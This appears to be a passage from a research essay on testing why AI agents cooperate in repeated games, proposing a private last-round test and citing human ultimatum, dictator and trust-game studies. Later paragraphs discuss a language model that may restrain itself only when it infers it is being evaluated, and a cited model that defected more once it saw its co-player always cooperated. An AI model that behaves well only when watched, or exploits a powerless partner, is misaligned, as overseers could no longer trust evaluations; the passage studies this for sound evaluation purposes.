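An agent that leaves passive bots alone is just as hard to interpret. It may care about its partner, or it may only suspect that the partner would retaliate. If a purely selfish agent can count the rounds in the 50-round game and thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a one-strike grim reciprocator, it should defect only in the last round. An agent that spares passive bots could also fear retaliation from someone else, such as a later partner who has seen what it did. Or it may cooperate out of habit, like the contest agents that received a training reward only for mutual cooperation.

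To separate these possibilities, the evaluator needs a situation in which the agent knows that taking is safe. The agent could make a single, private choice in the last round of a game after learning that its partner will cooperate whatever happens. In one version, the partner loses 3 when the agent takes, as usual. In the other, the evaluator changes the payoffs so that the partner receives the same amount whether or not the agent takes.

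| Reason for restraint | Taking is safe, and the partner loses 3 | Taking is safe, and the partner loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Takes | Takes |
| Concern for the partner | Holds back | Takes |
| Habit of cooperating | Holds back | Holds back |

An agent's concern for its partner can come in degrees. If an agent values each point of its partner's reward at half a point of its own, it will accept a gain of 2 when its partner loses 3, because it counts that loss as only 1.5. It would refuse the same gain if its partner stood to lose 5. The evaluator should therefore try several sizes of loss before concluding that an agent that gains at its partner's expense has no concern for it.

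This test, like any other that discloses the partner's type, suits language models better than reinforcement-learning agents, and it works only if the model believes the prompt.

Economists have run similar tests on people for decades. In ultimatum games, proposers often offer fair shares, but recipients often reject unfair ones, so proposers may be generous partly because they fear rejection. But most dictator-game experiments, in which recipients can't refuse, also find some generosity, so fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation.

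The Trust game is closer to the situation of a passive bot, because the powerless partner has already cooperated. The second player makes the last move in a single anonymous encounter, so fear of retaliation cannot explain why 75% of the Americans declined to take from a person. It is more surprising that 34% declined to take from an AI, since the AI had no use for the points.

Participants who held back from exploiting a co-player may still have feared somebody else's judgement. Reychler found that a pacifist fared better when opponents had to justify themselves afterwards, which suggests that some of their restraint came from concern about how others would judge them. Karpus and colleagues likewise mention that the Japanese participants may have been more concerned about their reputation, even with a machine as their partner. A language model could show similar restraint if it infers that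 somebody is evaluating its answers. Promising it privacy may not help much, because it has no way to check.

Das and Dube's model seems to have cooperated more out of caution than concern for its co-player, since it became more willing to defect once it recognised that the co-player always cooperated. Das and Dube also found unspoken ideas in the model's internal activity, including fear of punishment, so a model that cooperates without mentioning retaliation may still be responding to the threat of it.

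However, the experiment's prompt asked the model to serve its own long-run interest, so any concern for its partner was unlikely to show. A fairer test would give the same model no objective, tell it that its partner will cooperate in the final round whatever the model does, and ask only for its move in that round.
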